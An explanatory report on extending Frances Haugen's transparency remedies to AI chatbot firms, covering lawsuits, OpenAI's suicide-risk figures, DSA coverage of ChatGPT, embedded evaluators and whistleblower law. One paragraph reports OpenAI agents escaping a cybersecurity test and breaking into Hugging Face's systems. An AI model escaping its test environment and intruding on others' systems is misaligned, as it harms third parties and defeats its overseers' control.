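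The older cases reached juries in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put children at risk. In Los Angeles, jurors held Meta and YouTube liable for fostering addiction in a young user. Haugen was heartened by how fast the New Mexico jury decided, and calculated that the same penalty per resident nationwide would total tens of billions of dollars. Her estimate assumes that every state sues and wins as much. The New Mexico case also centered on child exploitation, which has little to do with flattery or long conversations. The Los Angeles verdict is the closer precedent for chatbots because it concerned the design of a product that kept a young person using it.

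Legal pressure was changing both industries by then. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to sweeping limits on how minors use Instagram and Facebook. Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then ban them altogether starting 25 November. A year later it named legal troubles among the reasons for its bankruptcy, and 40 state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, so families who had not settled may wait a long time for an outcome and may find little money left.

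## What does she want companies to reveal, and to whom?

Haugen developed most of her remedies with social media platforms in mind. For AI companies, she has backed the publication of safety plans, and protection and payment for whistleblowers. She does not seem to have made a specific proposal for auditing AI. Applying her ideas on metrics, audits and data access to chatbots therefore extends them, though she invited this when she told Sullivan that large language models needed a similar debate.

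### Numbers the company did not choose

Platforms were publishing transparency reports long before Haugen's leak. In 2023 she told Matsakis that these reports were "grossly misleading", because a company that picks and defines its own measures will pick ones that make it look good. Her example was Facebook's report on its most viewed posts, where "most viewed" could mean the posts that the most people saw or the posts with the most total views.

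If 1,000 people each see post A once and 300 people each see post B ten times, post A reaches more people, but post B gets three times as many views. A company that ranks posts by the number of people reached can therefore make post B look minor without lying, even if it is a conspiracy theory that the feed keeps showing to the same few hundred people.

OpenAI faced the same choice when it measured how often ChatGPT's users seem suicidal. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate amounts to at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that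 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these two figures how many people are in constant crisis. If 10,000 users each sent 100 messages in a week, the figures imply that 15 of the users and 500 of the million messages would show signs of crisis. If those 15 people wrote all 500, they averaged about 33 each, but one of them could have written 300 and the others about 14 each. Other users may also have written some of the 500, because the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

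OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the share of users as well as the share of messages, which is a third the size. A company that cared only about appearances would have published only the smaller figure. OpenAI also warned that small changes in method can greatly alter figures for such rare events. But it was less open about how well ChatGPT replied. It said that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 per cent less common, without saying how common they had been. That could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the people in crisis were children.

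Haugen wants outsiders to decide which questions companies must answer. She told Sullivan that platforms should have to publish weekly figures on how many children are online after 11 p.m., midnight, 1 a.m. and 2 a.m., because lack of sleep puts children at risk of many other problems. She was sure companies would then quickly find ways to help children log off. She also imagined apps having to show how many users regret the time they spend on them, much as new refrigerators carry labels showing their running costs. Regulators could ask chatbot companies almost the same questions.

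In a speech in Canberra in early 2024, again about platforms, she went further and said the law should make companies reveal the harms they know about and their plans for reducing them, according to *Frances Haugen calls for government to 'compel' Meta*. But a company that must disclose only what it knows has a reason to stop looking for harms, so a disclosure law also has to require companies to measure them. Facebook's slides about teenage girls existed because Facebook had paid for the research.

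AI law did little of this in late 2026. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, both rest mainly on self-assessment. The company picks the method, decides what counts as harmful and publishes the result, and nobody else has to confirm it. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, makes almost the same complaint that Haugen makes about platforms.

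Companies can also be slow to report accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for whistleblowers, says that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

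### Can only the company run the experiment?

Published figures can show how many teenagers are awake at 1 a.m., but not whether the product keeps them up. To find that out, someone has to change the product for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Haugen thought only the platforms could do this.

Meta let outside academics help design such experiments around the 2020 American election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the research as further evidence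 that the platforms' main features did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

The academics had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had introduced emergency ranking changes during the experiment, and that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources had dropped by at least 24 per cent. The ordinary feed used for comparison therefore had less news from untrustworthy sources than usual. The experiment's finding holds for those months but is a poor guide to what Facebook's algorithm does the rest of the time.

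Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues then ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model scored the posts in their feeds for hostility to the other party and to democratic norms, and the extension moved hostile posts up or down before the users saw them. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

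So Haugen's claim is too strong, because outsiders can run causal studies of a feed. They found an effect where the collaboration with Meta had found none, although the two experiments made different changes on different platforms. But their browser extension doesn't work in the phone app, and it can only rearrange posts that X has already chosen. The experiment also lasted only ten days, which is too short to show how years of use affect a child.

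Outsiders already experiment on chatbots, but they lack a record of how people use the commercial products. Anyone can collect public posts, but as Belli notes, only the user and the company can see a chat. An outside auditor may therefore have to ask users to donate their conversations.

### A legal right to the data

Companies have sometimes shared data voluntarily, and even a rival can benefit. Haugen told a Sydney panel in October 2023 that Facebook regularly used Twitter's data to find influence operations on its own site. Birmingham (2023) reports in *Facebook whistleblower* that outside researchers with access to a large sample of tweets would spot a campaign, and Twitter would then give Facebook the internet addresses behind it. By the time of the panel, Twitter had ended free access for academics and begun charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

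Haugen placed her hopes in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes large platforms and search engines assess their risks, undergo independent audits and give data to researchers. She told Matsakis it would be "transformative", because the public would have the right to ask questions and get answers. The right is narrower than she described, since researchers who want private data must apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest and can keep the data safe, and that their project concerns risks in the EU. If they pass, it sends the company a formal request.

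The DSA will soon cover at least part of ChatGPT. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations never search the web, and that it is unclear whether the law covers those. They think it might, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include ordinary chat.

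If the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search feature, researchers could study which news sites it cites but might not be able to study how it responds to a lonely teenager. The law also gives a wider group of researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but this is much less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because nearly everything on ChatGPT is private.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

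In late September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a White House accord under which each would work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives the more detailed account of how this would work. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact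 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On paper, METR has slightly more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which can redact anything confidential and has reserved the right to ask for more time. Both arrangements go well beyond what Facebook ever offered outsiders. But they are weaker than bank examinations, because a bank examiner's authority comes from the law and the bank cannot remove the examiner.

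These organisations also specialise in how AI models behave, especially whether they might deceive people or escape control, more than in what a product does to its users. An auditor of effects on users would need a standard to judge against. Krass reports in *Transparency* that Haugen asked an MIT summit in 2022 what data the platforms would have to publish to show that they were meeting their duty of care to children. There is no agreed answer yet for chatbots. When clinicians graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

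### Paying and protecting insiders

Support for whistleblowers is the remedy Haugen has applied most directly to AI. GRC Report's *Frances Haugen Advocates for AI Whistleblowing* summarises her 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which she said that the only people who know how an AI system works are often employees who have signed non-disclosure agreements. She wanted legal protection for them and cash rewards for tips. She wanted the rewards mainly because the prospect of one gives lawyers a reason to take on a client who may be about to lose her salary.

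The experience of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, supports her view of the agreements. In 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the case to argue that ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly. Most of it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. Haugen's lawyers had dealt with a similar problem by arguing that Facebook had lied to investors about its harms.

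The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time also covering contractors. It was still a proposal in August 2026. California's SB 53 is already law, but it protects warnings about danger only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

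Documents like Haugen's would probably not meet California's threshold. Suppose an employee found a study showing that a companion chatbot left a third of its loneliest teenage users worse off. That harm could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health, but it would be hard to present as a catastrophe. The federal bill is much closer to what Haugen wants.

Payment is less likely. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, so a tip about something lawful earns nothing. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) adds that the Trump administration has generally reduced enforcement and emphasised awards less, although the SEC and the Justice Department have signalled interest in AI cases.

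Haugen discussed whistleblowers again in the radio interview that WKNO carried on 7 October 2026. According to Koch, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after its president signed the White House accord.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny that they went beyond their jobs. Korbak had been a contact for METR, one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and reported being told that the problem was how those communications were handled. Balesni said OpenAI had lost trust over too much talking to outside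 safety organisations. Wang described opening an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reporting it within minutes.

The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI punishes candour, though Koch and the other advocates treat the case as proof that it does. A company may dismiss people for mishandling secrets, and OpenAI holds the messages that would show whether these three did so. But even if OpenAI is right, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with evaluators may tell the next evaluator less. Outside evaluation depends on employees knowing what they may safely say, and neither a redaction clause nor the federal bill's protection for warnings of danger clearly settles that for everyday conversations.

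### Privacy, trade secrets and security

People tell chatbots things they would never post, so opening their conversations to researchers could hurt the users whom the research is meant to protect. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic whose app collected Facebook users' data. Discussing this risk on platforms, Haugen said that nobody needs to let academics "root around in the raw data". Her nonprofit's project on "minimum viable queries" looked for the smallest set of published figures that would make a difference. Such figures can show how many children are online at midnight, but a study of how a chatbot's replies to one depressed person change over six months needs the conversations themselves, with either the user's consent or a secure system that lets researchers take away only totals.

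To the objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets, Haugen replies that most industries sell products that anyone can take apart. The analogy is weaker for AI, because a rival who takes apart a car still has to build a factory, while one who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can simply run the model. But most of what she wants published concerns users rather than how the models are built, and a competitor would learn little from the number of teenagers awake at 1 a.m. The DSA also lets a company object to a data request that would expose trade secrets, provided it suggests another way to supply the information.

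She does not seem to have addressed the security objection as it applies to AI, which is that a report on how testers got around a model's safeguards can teach criminals to do the same. Software security researchers usually handle this risk by telling the company first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. AI companies can reasonably redact or delay reports on the same terms, but a company that decides for itself what is confidential can also use redactions and delays to hide embarrassing findings.

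Haugen says other people can act on the numbers companies reveal, though full disclosure may still change nothing. She told Sullivan that advertisers cannot organise a boycott over hate speech, or investors sell their shares, until they know how much of it there is. Chatbot companies that rely on subscriptions have fewer advertisers to lose, but their customers can cancel.

She also knows that legal rights can go unenforced. By her recollection, Ireland's data protection authority had never responded to roughly 95 per cent of complaints under Europe's privacy law. The DSA has had more force so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
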